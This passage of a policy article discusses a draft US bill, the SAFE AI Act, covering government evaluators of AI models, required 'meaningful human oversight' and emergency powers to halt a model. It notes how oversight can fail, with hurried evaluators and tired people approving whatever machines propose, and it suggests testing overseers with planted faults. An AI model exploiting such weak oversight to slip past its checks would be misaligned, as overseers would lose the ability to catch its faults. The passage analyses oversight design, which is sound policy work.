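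Government evaluators can be as hurried, bored and trusting as anyone else, and those who work inside a company for years may come to share its views. But evaluators have some advantages over the engineer on the night shift. They examine few models, can take weeks over each one, and do not lose money if they reject it. Congress could protect those advantages by limiting how many models each evaluator handles and by testing evaluators on models with known faults.

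The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow officials to ban fully automated AI research. Green's objection applies here, because a company could satisfy a badly written rule by having tired people approve whatever the machines propose. To make the oversight meaningful, officials would have to specify how many planted faults the overseers must catch as well as how many overseers there must be.

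None of the three proposals is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but would at first have to use them without the standards and resident evaluators that the rest of the act is meant to provide.
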